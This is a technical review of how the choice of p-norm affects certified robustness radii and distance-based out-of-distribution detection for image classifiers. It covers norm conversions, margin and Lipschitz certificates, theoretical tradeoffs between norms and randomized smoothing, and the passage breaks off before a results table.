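# Choice of Distance Metric in Certified Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Detection

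## Norms, certified radii and out-of-distribution scores

An image classifier takes an image, as a list of pixel values, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Researchers have known since about 2013 that small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can alter the label while the picture looks the same to a person. The altered images are called adversarial examples. Research on certified robustness tries to rule them out by proving that no change to a given image within a certain distance can alter its label. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection addresses a different problem. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will return one of its ten labels for any input, often with high confidence, and an OOD detector is meant to flag inputs that belong to none of the ten. Many detectors do this by measuring how far an input lies from the training data.

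Both fields therefore need a way to measure distance, and the usual ways, though all valid, can give very different results. For example, images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers per image, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. Suppose one change raises every number by one grey level, 1/255, which hardly anyone would notice, and another switches a single number from 0 to 1. The second change has size 1 by all three of the usual measures. The first has size 12 if we add up the absolute changes, 0.22 if we use straight-line distance, and 0.004 if we take the largest change to any single number.

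### Norms, balls and threat models

The three measures belong to one family. For a change δ with entries δ₁ to δ_d, the p-norm is

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p),

where p can be any number from 1 upwards. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give this textbook definition at the start of their review. With p = 1 it is the sum of absolute changes, or Manhattan norm, and with p = 2 it is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows the largest entry dominates the sum, and at p = infinity only that entry is left, which gives the maximum norm. Papers write the three as l1, l2 and l-infinity. The distance between two images is the norm of their difference, and the ball of radius r around an image is the set of all points within distance r of it.

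In two dimensions, the Euclidean ball of radius r is a disc. The Manhattan ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes at distance r from the centre, and the maximum-norm ball is a square with sides of length 2r parallel to the axes. The diamond fits inside the disc, the disc fits inside the square, and all three touch at the same four points on the axes.

A threat model is the set of changes that a classifier is supposed to withstand, and in this literature it is nearly always such a ball. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the norm and the radius part of the robustness specification, so a claim that a classifier is robust is incomplete without both. It also concedes that the norms are imperfect models of human perception, but values them for being explicit. These balls exclude many changes, such as a slight rotation, which leaves a picture recognisable but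 moves it a long way in every p-norm. Text has no natural p-norm, and Luo and colleagues point instead to edit distance, which counts the characters that one must insert, delete or replace.

A certified radius is a distance from an input, in a stated norm, within which a proof guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same. It is usually smaller than the true distance to the nearest input with a different label, because the exact distance takes a lot of computation to find. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) also stress in *Position* that the proof shows only that the label is constant, not that it is correct. Their example is a classifier that returns the same class with the same confidence for every input, so every input gets a certificate even though the classifier is useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also have a valid certificate.

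The usual summary statistic for certified robustness is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies out to at least a stated radius. It equals ordinary accuracy at radius zero and never rises as the radius grows. Computing it requires true labels, which are available for a test set but not for a deployed system. Cullen and colleagues base much of their case against treating certificates as security on this difference.

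### Converting a radius from one norm to another

The nesting of diamond, disc and square holds in any number of dimensions, because a vector's largest absolute entry never exceeds its Euclidean length, which never exceeds its Manhattan length. A certificate for the maximum-norm ball of radius r therefore also covers the Euclidean and Manhattan balls of radius r.

In the other direction, a Euclidean certificate of radius r covers the maximum-norm ball of radius r/√d and no larger one. At a corner of a maximum-norm ball of radius s, all d entries have moved by s, so the corner's Euclidean distance from the centre is s√d. The corner fits inside the Euclidean ball of radius r only if s is at most r/√d.

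In general, a certificate that holds in the p-norm with radius r also protects against an attacker who works in the q-norm. The radius stays r if q is smaller than p, and becomes r divided by d^(1/p − 1/q) if q is larger. Cullen and colleagues combine the two cases as r multiplied by the smaller of 1 and d^(1/q − 1/p). The exponent 1/p − 1/q is 1/2 from Manhattan to Euclidean and from Euclidean to maximum, and 1 from Manhattan to maximum.

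For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. For ImageNet at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels, d = 150,528 and √d is about 388. The table gives the radius that a certificate of radius 1 guarantees in each norm, with CIFAR-10 first and ImageNet second.

| Certificate of radius 1 in | Manhattan radius covered | Euclidean radius covered | Maximum-norm radius covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan norm | 1 / 1 | 0.018 / 0.0026 | 0.00033 / 0.0000066 |
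| Euclidean norm | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0.018 / 0.0026 |
| Maximum norm | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

These factors can turn a large certified radius in one norm into a negligible one in another. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) gives the example of a Manhattan radius of 4 on CIFAR-10, which guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.072. The paper's own Euclidean results start at a radius of 36/255, or 0.14. Dividing by 55.4 converts this to a maximum-norm radius of about two thirds of one grey level. A certificate at that radius therefore does not by itself rule out an attack that shifts every colour value by one grey level, the change described at the start of this section.

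The table does not show that maximum-norm certificates are stronger in practice, because it compares equal radii and the two norms are certified at different ones. A maximum-norm certificate of 8/255, for example, covers a Euclidean ball of radius 8/255, well short of the Euclidean radius of 36/255. At radii like these, neither ball contains the other, so each certificate rules out attacks that the other does not.

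### The margin certificate

The simplest certificate comes from a linear score, and many others follow the same pattern. Suppose a two-class classifier computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and chooses the class by the sign. The margin m is the absolute value of the score, which is how far the score has to move before the label flips. A change δ to the input moves the score by w·δ, so we need to find the largest movement an attacker can cause within a given limit on the size of δ.

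The dual norm supplies it. Each p-norm has a partner q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1: Manhattan and maximum are partners, and Euclidean is its own. Hölder's inequality states that w·δ is never larger than ‖w‖_q times ‖δ‖_p, and for every w some δ reaches that limit. An attacker with a maximum-norm budget ε moves every pixel value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and gains ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With a Manhattan budget the best plan is to spend everything on the one pixel value with the largest weight. With a Euclidean budget it is to move straight along w. The label is therefore safe exactly as long as the budget stays below

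r = m / ‖w‖_q.

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, prove the maximum-norm and Euclidean cases in a line or two each. For more than two classes, they repeat the argument for every rival class, using the gap between the two scores as the margin and the difference between the two weight vectors as w. The smallest resulting radius is the certificate. Once the weights are known, computing it takes one evaluation of the classifier and a few sums.

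A linear classifier's certified radius is the input's margin divided by the dual norm of the weight vector, so it can depend heavily on the choice of norm. Take the margin to be 1 and compare two weight vectors of Euclidean length 1. The first puts all its weight on one pixel value. Its Manhattan, Euclidean and maximum norms are all 1, so the certified radius is 1 in every norm. The second spreads its weight evenly over 3,072 values, each with a weight of about 0.018, so its Manhattan norm is about 55.4 and its maximum norm is about 0.018. Because these two norms are dual to each other, the certified radius is about 55.4 in the Manhattan norm and 0.018 in the maximum norm, while the Euclidean radius is still 1.

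The last three numbers can all describe the same attack, which shifts each of the 3,072 values by 0.018 (between four and five grey levels) and lands exactly on the decision boundary. Its total change is 55.4, its straight-line length is 1 and its largest single change is 0.018. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that this matters in high dimension because many small coordinate changes can add up coherently, so a model that relies on many weak features is exposed to an attacker who shifts them all slightly at once.

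A Euclidean radius of 1 guarantees a maximum-norm radius of 0.018, because the conversion has to hold for every classifier, including the worst one. The classifier with spread-out weights has exactly this maximum-norm radius, while the one with single-pixel weights has a radius of 1, which is 55 times larger.

Steunou and colleagues use the same formula to argue for sparse weights. They compare image compression by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the training data vary most, with a sparse variant in which each direction involves few pixels. They argue that sparsity shrinks both dual norms and so enlarges both the maximum-norm and Euclidean radii. However, their lemma only bounds those norms from above, and the claim looks weaker for the Euclidean radius. Replacing the spread-out vector with the single-pixel one, which is as sparse as possible, raises the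 maximum-norm radius 55-fold but leaves the Euclidean radius unchanged. It also cuts the Manhattan radius, which they do not analyze, 55-fold.

### From linear scores to networks

A neural network's slope varies from input to input, so a certificate needs a limit on the slope that holds everywhere the attacker can go. The Lipschitz constant is such a limit. It is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input, and like a certified radius, it depends on the norms used. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) uses a first step that subtracts the average colour from an image and appends the absolute values of the result. This step can double the size of a change in the Manhattan norm and multiply it by √2 in the Euclidean norm. In the maximum norm the size stays the same, because a duplicate does not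 raise the largest entry.

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, with the p-norm on both the input and the list of class scores, and let m be the gap between the top score and the runner-up. Luo and colleagues prove that no change with a p-norm below

m / (2^(1 − 1/p) × L)

can alter the label. The power of 2 arises because an attacker can work on both scores, pushing the top one down and the runner-up up. In the maximum norm each of them can move by the full L times the budget, so the gap closes at twice that rate and the factor is 2. In the Manhattan norm the two movements share one total and the factor is 1. The Euclidean case lies between, at √2.

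Singla and colleagues start from a certificate with that √2 in it. Their networks have a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by design, so the radius is the margin divided by √2. They improve on this by treating the last layer as a linear score. For each rival class, they divide the score gap by the Euclidean distance between the last-layer weight rows of the predicted class and the rival, and they take the smallest result. If the rows are perpendicular and of length 1, every pair is √2 apart and the radius is the same as before. If the rows may point in other directions, some pairs are closer together, which gives a larger radius for the same gap.

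For an ordinary network, the hard part is finding the Lipschitz constant L. Each layer stretches distances by at most its own constant, so the product of the layers' constants is a valid upper bound on L, and it takes little compute. Luo and colleagues call this bound typically loose. For example, if the first layer doubles one direction and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse, each layer has constant 2 and the product is 4. But together the layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, and the certified radius is a quarter of what it could be. Some methods compute the exact constant near a given input, but only for small networks. Estimates from sampled slopes are often closer to the true constant, but they don't guarantee an upper bound because the sample can miss the steepest point.

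Pfrommer and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by restricting the network. After the simple first step described above, their score is a convex function, which never falls below any of its tangent planes. The slope at the input itself is therefore enough for a proof, and the radius is the score divided by both the dual norm of that slope and the Lipschitz constant of the first step. The certificate covers only one of two classes, which is acceptable where attackers try to change the classification in only one direction, as when they disguise malware as harmless software.

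Their results also fit the dual-norm relationship. As images grow, a classifier tends to depend less on any single pixel, so the largest entry of the gradient shrinks and the Manhattan radius grows. The sum of the entries increases with image size, which reduces the maximum-norm radius. On malware files encoded as 512 × 512 images, their Manhattan radii were two orders of magnitude larger than those of randomized smoothing, a method that classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input and, with Gaussian noise, certifies a Euclidean radius. Each pixel in these images represents one byte, and changing a byte adds at most 1 to the Manhattan distance, so a radius of r covers any change to fewer than r bytes. Pfrommer and colleagues are cautious about the practical value, because reordering unrelated instructions can produce a huge distance without changing a program's behaviour.

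### Scores, thresholds and the two error measures

OOD detection is the task of deciding whether an input is so unlike the training data that no label should apply. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the classes stay the same, as when photographs become sketches or an attacker alters the pixels. Under semantic shift, the inputs come from classes that were not in the training set. Most OOD work concerns semantic shift. In a common test, researchers train a classifier on CIFAR-10 and then mix in images of house numbers, assuming that the two sets share no labels.

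An OOD detector gives each input a score and compares it with a threshold to decide whether the input is OOD. The earliest baseline used the classifier's own confidence as the score. Distance-based detectors use the input's distance to the training data, or to a summary of the data, and classify inputs beyond the threshold as OOD. A stricter threshold catches more OOD inputs but also rejects more normal ones.

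AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, allows OOD scores to be compared without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of normal inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input is scored as more unusual than a random normal one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Suppose four normal inputs lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the training data and two OOD inputs lie at 2.5 and 5. The OOD input is farther away in six of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

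Unlike AUROC, FPR95 uses a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of normal inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs also accepted at that threshold, so lower is better. A detector can do well on AUROC and badly on FPR95. Suppose it gives 90% of normal inputs smaller distances than every OOD input, and the other 10% larger distances than every OOD input. Its AUROC is 90%. But to accept 95% of normal inputs, the threshold must include some of that 10%, and therefore every OOD input, so its FPR95 is 100%.

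Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so doubling or squaring every distance changes neither. A new distance therefore matters for a detector only if it reorders the inputs, as the p-norms reordered the two pixel changes at the start. A certificate's radius, however, is a quantity in a particular unit, and a factor of 55 can determine whether the certificate is useful.

### Distance between inputs and distance between features

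Certificates and detectors also tend to measure distance in different spaces. A certificate concerns the distance between the pixels of the original image and those of the altered one, because the attacker can change only the pixels. Yang and colleagues note that distance-based detectors usually work in feature space. These detectors pass the image through the network, take the activations of a late layer as a feature vector and compare that vector with those of the training images. The comparison may use Euclidean distance, or Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction by how much the training data vary along it, or cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths.

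If the map from pixels to features has Lipschitz constant L, a change of size r to an image moves its feature vector by at most L times r. The constant does not limit how far apart two images can be when their features are close. A layer that reduces the number of dimensions must cancel some directions entirely, so two images that differ only along those directions have identical features, however far apart their pixels are. A detector that uses only the features cannot distinguish them under any norm.

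Researchers choose distances for different reasons in input space and feature space. In input space, the norm is an assumption about what an attacker can do, so a proof in the wrong norm is still valid but doesn't cover the intended attacker. In feature space, training shapes the coordinates, no attack budget is defined in them, and researchers mostly pick the distance that gives the best AUROC or FPR95 on the available OOD sets.

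## Proofs that one decision boundary can be robust in one norm and fragile in another

A linear classifier that spreads its weights evenly has a large certified radius in the Manhattan norm and a tiny one in the maximum norm. Some other boundary might do well in both. Several researchers have studied this possibility using artificial problems simple enough that they can calculate the best boundary for each norm exactly.

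### Two classes on concentric spheres

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) put two classes on concentric spheres in d-dimensional space, one of radius r₁ and the other of larger radius r₂. Every point of each sphere is a possible input, so the result does not depend on a training sample. A classifier is any surface that separates the two spheres.

For each norm, the proofs define a best boundary, called the decision axis, which consists of the points equally far from both classes in that norm. They measure a boundary's robustness by its reach, the distance from the boundary to the nearest input.

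In the Euclidean norm the decision axis is the sphere halfway between the two classes. If the classes have radii 1 and 3, the axis has radius 2 and every input is at distance 1 from it.

In the maximum norm the growing ball is a cube with its faces perpendicular to the coordinate axes. Take the north pole of the inner sphere, the point whose coordinates are all zero except the last, which is r₁. Rest a cube of half-width Δ on this pole, so that the cube's centre is Δ above it. Then enlarge the cube, keeping it on the pole, until its top corners touch the outer sphere. A top corner has d − 1 coordinates of size Δ and a last coordinate of r₁ + 2Δ, so this happens when

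(d − 1)Δ² + (r₁ + 2Δ)² = r₂².

In high dimension the first term dominates, and Δ is roughly √(r₂² − r₁²) / √d. For radii 1 and 3, the exact solution is 0.26 in 100 dimensions and 0.050 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The cube's corners are √d times as far from its centre as its faces are, so they reach the outer sphere while Δ is still small.

The cube touches both classes, so its centre is on the maximum-norm axis. The centre is directly above the pole, at a Euclidean distance of Δ. An attacker who starts at the pole can therefore cross the maximum-norm axis with a Euclidean step of 0.050, but needs a step of 1 to cross the Euclidean axis. In general, the Euclidean reach of the maximum-norm axis is smaller by a factor of order √d.

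This weakness is concentrated near the poles. On the diagonal, where all coordinates have the same size, the cube's corners point straight inwards and outwards, and both axes lie at radius 2. A random direction in high dimension resembles the diagonal more than a pole because its length is spread over many coordinates. For radii 1 and 3, a direct calculation puts the maximum-norm axis at a radius of about 1.86 in random directions, however large d becomes, so typical inputs keep most of their Euclidean margin. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell remark that most of this axis approaches the inner sphere as d grows, but the calculation contradicts this, and their proof covers only the poles.

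Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. Their example does not establish this when robustness is measured by reach. In the maximum norm, the closest inputs from opposite classes lie on the diagonal, (r₂ − r₁)/√d apart, so no boundary can have a reach of more than half that distance. The middle sphere attains this limit, which is 0.018 for radii 1 and 3 in 3,072 dimensions. It therefore has the best possible reach in both norms. The maximum-norm axis has the same maximum-norm reach but a far smaller Euclidean one. The theorem therefore shows that a boundary with optimal reach in the maximum norm can be fragile in the Euclidean norm, but not that it must be.

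They also trained networks on the spheres with a loss function from Wong and Kolter, which penalizes an upper bound on the worst error within a maximum-norm ball. They found that Euclidean attacks succeeded with smaller changes as the dimension d grew, and they compared the results with 1/√d, the size at which their theory suggests such attacks should start to work. The trend agrees with the theorem but does not show that the networks had learned the maximum-norm axis. In another experiment in the same paper, ordinarily trained networks also lost Euclidean robustness as the space around two circles gained dimensions, so a decline with dimension can occur without maximum-norm training.

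Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use the theorem to reinterpret results on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Madry and colleagues had trained a classifier to resist maximum-norm attacks, and Schott and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to 35% under Euclidean attacks and to 0% under attacks that limit only the number of changed pixels. Schott and colleagues called this overfitting to the maximum norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the classifier resists the attacks it was trained to resist, and that the alternatives from Schott and colleagues have the same problem. One of these was 80% accurate under Euclidean attacks and 8% under maximum-norm attacks, while a variant scored 39% and 77%. A conflict between the norms would explain these figures, but they would also arise if a boundary that is good in both norms exists and training fails to find it.

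### A task in which two norms exclude each other

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that robustness in the maximum norm can conflict with robustness in the Manhattan norm. In its task, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y most of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where η is of order 1/√d. The weak features together predict the label well, though each alone gives almost no information about it.

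A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands every maximum-norm change below 1, but an attacker can reverse that feature with a small change in the Manhattan norm. A classifier that adds up the weak features withstands Manhattan changes of order √d on average, but it fails against a tiny maximum-norm change of 2η, which moves the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy.

By the theorem, no classifier can be robust in both norms. If the attacker may use either a Manhattan budget of 2 or a maximum-norm budget of 2η, every classifier has an error of at least 1/2 averaged over the two attacks, which is the error of a classifier that always answers +1.

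This holds because two changes to the inputs can make the classes indistinguishable. One flips the strong feature of a class +1 input, which is a change of size 2 in the Manhattan norm. The other raises each weak feature of a class −1 input by 2η. Both altered inputs then have a strong feature that usually equals −1 and weak features with mean +η. Their distributions are identical, so no classifier can tell which class an altered input came from. The theorem extends to other pairs of dual norms, except for the Euclidean norm paired with itself.

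For some data, the same classifier is optimal against both Euclidean and maximum-norm attacks. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) analyzes a case in which the best classifiers against Euclidean attacks depend on a single coordinate. Euclidean and maximum-norm balls of the same radius extend equally far along one coordinate, so such a classifier has the same error under both attacks. A maximum-norm attacker can do everything a Euclidean attacker with the same budget can, so no classifier can have a maximum-norm error below the lowest possible Euclidean error, which the single-coordinate classifier achieves under both attacks.

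### Robustness curves

Reach and accuracy at a fixed radius are each a single number, and reach describes only the most exposed input. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposes plotting robustness at every radius. At each radius ε, the curve gives the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong either unchanged or after some change of norm at most ε. The curve starts at the ordinary error rate and never falls. Certified accuracy at radius ε can be no higher than one minus the curve's height there, because an input cannot be certified if a successful attack exists within that radius.

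For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve horizontally. Each input's distance to the boundary is its margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, so the ratio between its distances in two norms is the same for every input. That ratio differs between classifiers, so changing the norm can still reverse the ranking of two linear classifiers, as it does when one puts all its weight on a single pixel and the other spreads its weight evenly.

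With a curved boundary, the robustness curves can also differ in shape. Göpfert and colleagues use a parabola in the plane and place all the inputs at Euclidean distance 1 from it, at various points along its length. The Euclidean curve jumps from 0 to 1 at ε = 1. The other two curves rise in several steps, because the ratio between the distances depends on the direction of the shortest path to the boundary. The three distances can coincide when that path runs along an axis, but when it runs diagonally, the Euclidean distance differs from each of the others by a factor of up to √2, the largest possible in two dimensions. With a different arrangement of inputs around the same parabola, the three curves are almost identical.

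The maximum norm of a vector is never larger than its other p-norms, so for every classifier and at any given ε, the maximum-norm curve is at least as high as the others. Göpfert and colleagues print this inequality backwards in their explanation, but their conclusion and the chain of inequalities they derive it from are correct. A high maximum-norm curve therefore does not show fragility in the other norms.

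A follow-up, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020), finds that comparing classifiers at a single threshold and norm can heavily bias their ranking, and recommends comparing whole robustness curves. This takes a lot of computation for large networks, because it requires estimating the smallest change to each input that fools the classifier. The estimates come from attacks, which may miss a smaller change, so an estimated curve can make a network look more robust than it is.

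### When the attacker chooses the metric after training

The proofs above assume the attacker's norm is known. Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, let the attacker pick a metric from a known class after the classifier is trained. They construct a task that a small model can solve robustly if the metric is known in advance, but that no small model can solve robustly otherwise.

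The metrics are weighted Hamming distances: the distance between two inputs with n features is the sum of the weights of the features in which they differ. The attacker must keep this distance below 1, so it cannot change a feature of weight 1. Every other feature has weight 1/n, so changing one adds little to the distance. Choosing a metric therefore means choosing which features the attacker cannot change.

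A simplified version of the task has three features, each an encryption of the class label under its own secret key. The metric protects two of the three. If the learner knows the metric, it stores the key to one protected feature, and the classifier decrypts that feature and is always right. If the learner does not know the metric but can store all three keys, the classifier decrypts all three features and takes a majority vote, which one altered feature cannot overturn. But if the keys are so long that the model has room for only one, the attacker can choose a metric that leaves that key's feature unprotected and replace the feature with an encryption of the opposite label. The other two features still hold the correct label, but the classifier cannot decrypt them.

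The limit on model size is essential because without it, a model could store all its training data and train a new classifier whenever the metric was specified.

The full version has n features and keys of length ℓ. A model of size ℓ is enough when the metric is known. When it is unknown, a model of size nℓ is enough for every metric in the class, but an efficient attacker defeats any model smaller than nℓ/2. With 10,000 features, the model for an unknown metric must therefore be at least 5,000 times as large as the model for a known one.

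The proof has to rule out a model that saves space by storing only part of each key. Döttling and colleagues therefore use big-key encryption, in which the keys are long random strings and knowing most of a key does not help to decrypt anything. They build it from either of two standard assumptions: Decisional Diffie–Hellman, that certain products of secret exponents look random to any efficient algorithm, or Learning with Errors, that certain noisy linear equations are hard to solve. Both assumptions are unproven, though cryptographers widely rely on them.

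The attacker does not need the secret keys, because anyone can encrypt a label with the short public keys, and the attacker may also query the classifier. The attacker swaps the label in one feature across many inputs and checks whether the classifier's accuracy changes. If accuracy changes, the model must contain that feature's key. After testing every feature this way, the attacker chooses a metric that protects none of the features the classifier uses and swaps the label in all of them.

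This result rules out a general method that produces compact classifiers robust under every metric someone might later choose. We can conclude little from it about photographs, where the evidence for a class is not encrypted. The metrics it uses also differ in which features they protect rather than in the value of p.

### Comparing balls of equal volume

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) argue in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that no norm is right for every task. They require that a human observer would assign all images within the chosen distance of an original to the same class. A norm suits a task if it allows a large region that meets this requirement.

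Goodfellow had argued for the maximum norm on MNIST by comparing it with the Euclidean norm. A Euclidean ball of radius 3.96 around a digit can contain both a natural 3 and a natural 7. Goodfellow divided this radius by √784, for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and found that a maximum-norm ball of the resulting radius, 0.14, contained none of the class changes he had tried. Fawzi and colleagues object that this ball fits inside the Euclidean one and fills a vanishingly small share of its volume, so one would expect it to contain fewer problem images. They propose comparing balls of equal volume, which raises the maximum-norm radius to about 0.3. They still think the maximum norm is probably better for MNIST, because nearly all of its pixels are black or white and turning one digit into another requires large changes to some of them.

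The counterexample is a set of low-contrast pictures of sports balls, in which every pixel differs by less than 0.11 between any two images. A maximum-norm ball of radius 0.11 around the basketball image therefore contains the football image, and even an image of an umbrella, which belongs to neither class. The Euclidean ball of the same volume excludes both because the small differences add up over many pixels.

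The equal-volume radius follows from two formulas. A maximum-norm ball of radius s is a cube of volume (2s)^d. A Euclidean ball of radius r has volume π^(d/2) r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Setting the two volumes equal and using Stirling's approximation for Γ gives, for large d,

s ≈ √(πe/2) × r/√d ≈ 2.07 r/√d.

Fawzi and colleagues give the inverse of this constant, 0.48. For a Euclidean certificate of radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the maximum-norm ball of equal volume has a radius of about 4.8/255, whereas the largest one that fits inside the Euclidean ball has a radius of 2.3/255. Volume scales with the radius to the power 3,072, the number of input dimensions, so this factor of about two between the radii means that the smaller ball fills only about one part in 10⁹⁶⁶ of the Euclidean ball.

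The Euclidean certificate guarantees protection in the maximum norm only up to 2.3/255, not 4.8/255. An attack that raises every colour value by three grey levels lies inside the cube of equal volume, but its Euclidean length is 0.65, so the certificate does not cover it. Conversely, a change of 0.4 to a single colour value is inside the Euclidean ball but far outside the cube.

Although the two regions have the same volume, they hardly overlap. A random point in the cube lies about 0.6 from the centre in Euclidean distance, with very little variation, so nearly all of the cube is outside the ball of radius 0.5. A random point in the ball typically has about 120 of its 3,072 coordinates beyond the faces of the cube. Two certificates that cover equal volumes can therefore rule out very different attacks.

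Volume would be more relevant if attackers picked changes at random, but they search for the worst point. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a linear classifier tolerates random noise larger than its smallest adversarial change by a factor of order √d. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the volume of the overlap between a maximum-norm ball and a Euclidean ball to estimate how likely a Euclidean attack is to fool a maximum-norm defence. It concludes that the defence is unlikely to work, but a point outside the certified ball may still get the right label.

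Certificates in different norms cannot be ranked by radius alone. One certificate is stronger than another against every attacker only if its certified region contains the other's. If neither region contains the other, the ranking depends on which changes to the input the attacker can make.

### How far real images resemble the constructions

In each of these constructions, the researchers know exactly which inputs belong to each class. Nobody can write down the set of all cat photographs, so nobody can compute its decision axis in any norm. *Adversarial Spheres*, another study of two concentric spheres, describes its data as a very simple synthetic case and expresses only a hope that the analysis will help with real data. It proves that any model that misclassifies a small constant fraction of a sphere is vulnerable to changes of order 1/√d, a result that depends on the geometry of spheres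 in high dimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell expect the Euclidean and maximum-norm axes to differ wherever the classes are noticeably curved, and they think this is common in practice, but they do not measure it on images.

*Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) measured how attacks in different norms overlap on real images by taking adversarial changes found in one norm and checking how many fell within the chosen radius in another. None of the maximum-norm changes lay inside the Euclidean or Manhattan ball on any of the four image collections tested. Every Euclidean change lay inside the maximum-norm ball on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, but only 0.3% and 16% did on the other two collections.

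On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Euclidean attacks found few errors in networks trained to be provably robust in the maximum norm. For more than 99% of test images, however, the proofs could not rule out a Euclidean attack, because the maximum-norm ball contained the attacks that were found but not the whole Euclidean ball.

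## Proofs about which norms randomized smoothing can certify

We can't directly calculate how robust a large neural network's decision boundary is, because nobody can describe exactly where the boundary lies. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by building a new classifier from any existing one, called the base classifier. The new classifier's certificate depends only on how often the base classifier predicts each class for noisy copies of the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest guarantee that these frequencies can support when the noise is Gaussian. It also certified a classifier on full-size ImageNet images, which no other type of certified defence had done at the time.

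### From votes to a radius

The smoothed classifier returns the label with the most votes. The noise adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Nobody can compute the exact vote shares for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
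2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. From the count, compute a value p such that the candidate's true vote share is at least p, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the candidate and the Euclidean radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The count must use new copies because the leading label in a sample tends to be overrepresented in that sample. Unlike a margin certificate, this one has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. It is also slow to compute. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, while a prediction without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

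Suppose σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, which requires about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes. The certified Euclidean radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Dividing by √d gives a maximum-norm radius of 5.35/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76/255 on ImageNet. The certificate therefore covers a shift of five grey levels in every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image, but less than one grey level in an ImageNet image.

### Why Gaussian noise certifies a Euclidean ball

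When an attacker moves the image by δ, its noisy copies also move by δ. We know only that the base classifier gives the winning label to at least a share p of the original noisy copies. The proof determines how small that share could become after the move.

The worst base classifier puts its wrong labels where the ratio of the new cloud's density to the old one's is highest. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ and grows with that distance. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and gives the wrong label to everything beyond it. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

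Measured along δ, the old cloud is an ordinary normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so a boundary that leaves a share p on the near side lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. Moving the cloud towards it by ‖δ‖₂ reduces the winning share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This stays above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. If the algorithm also has an upper bound p₂ on the runner-up's share, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), which equals σΦ⁻¹(p) when p₂ = 1 − p.

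The formula contains neither the number of dimensions nor any property of the network. It is also a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, because Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of Euclidean distance. For a two-class linear base classifier, smoothing does not change the predictions, and the formula gives the true distance to the boundary.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the guarantee cannot be larger. For every change longer than the certified radius, some base classifier with the same vote shares would give a different smoothed label. The changes certifiable from Gaussian votes alone therefore form exactly a Euclidean ball, and dividing its radius by √d gives the largest certifiable maximum-norm radius. In the CIFAR-10 example, this is 5.35/255.

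More noise increases the radius for a given vote share, but it makes images harder to recognize. Cohen and colleagues report the following results for ImageNet, using the best σ they tried at each radius. The last column gives the radius converted to the maximum norm.

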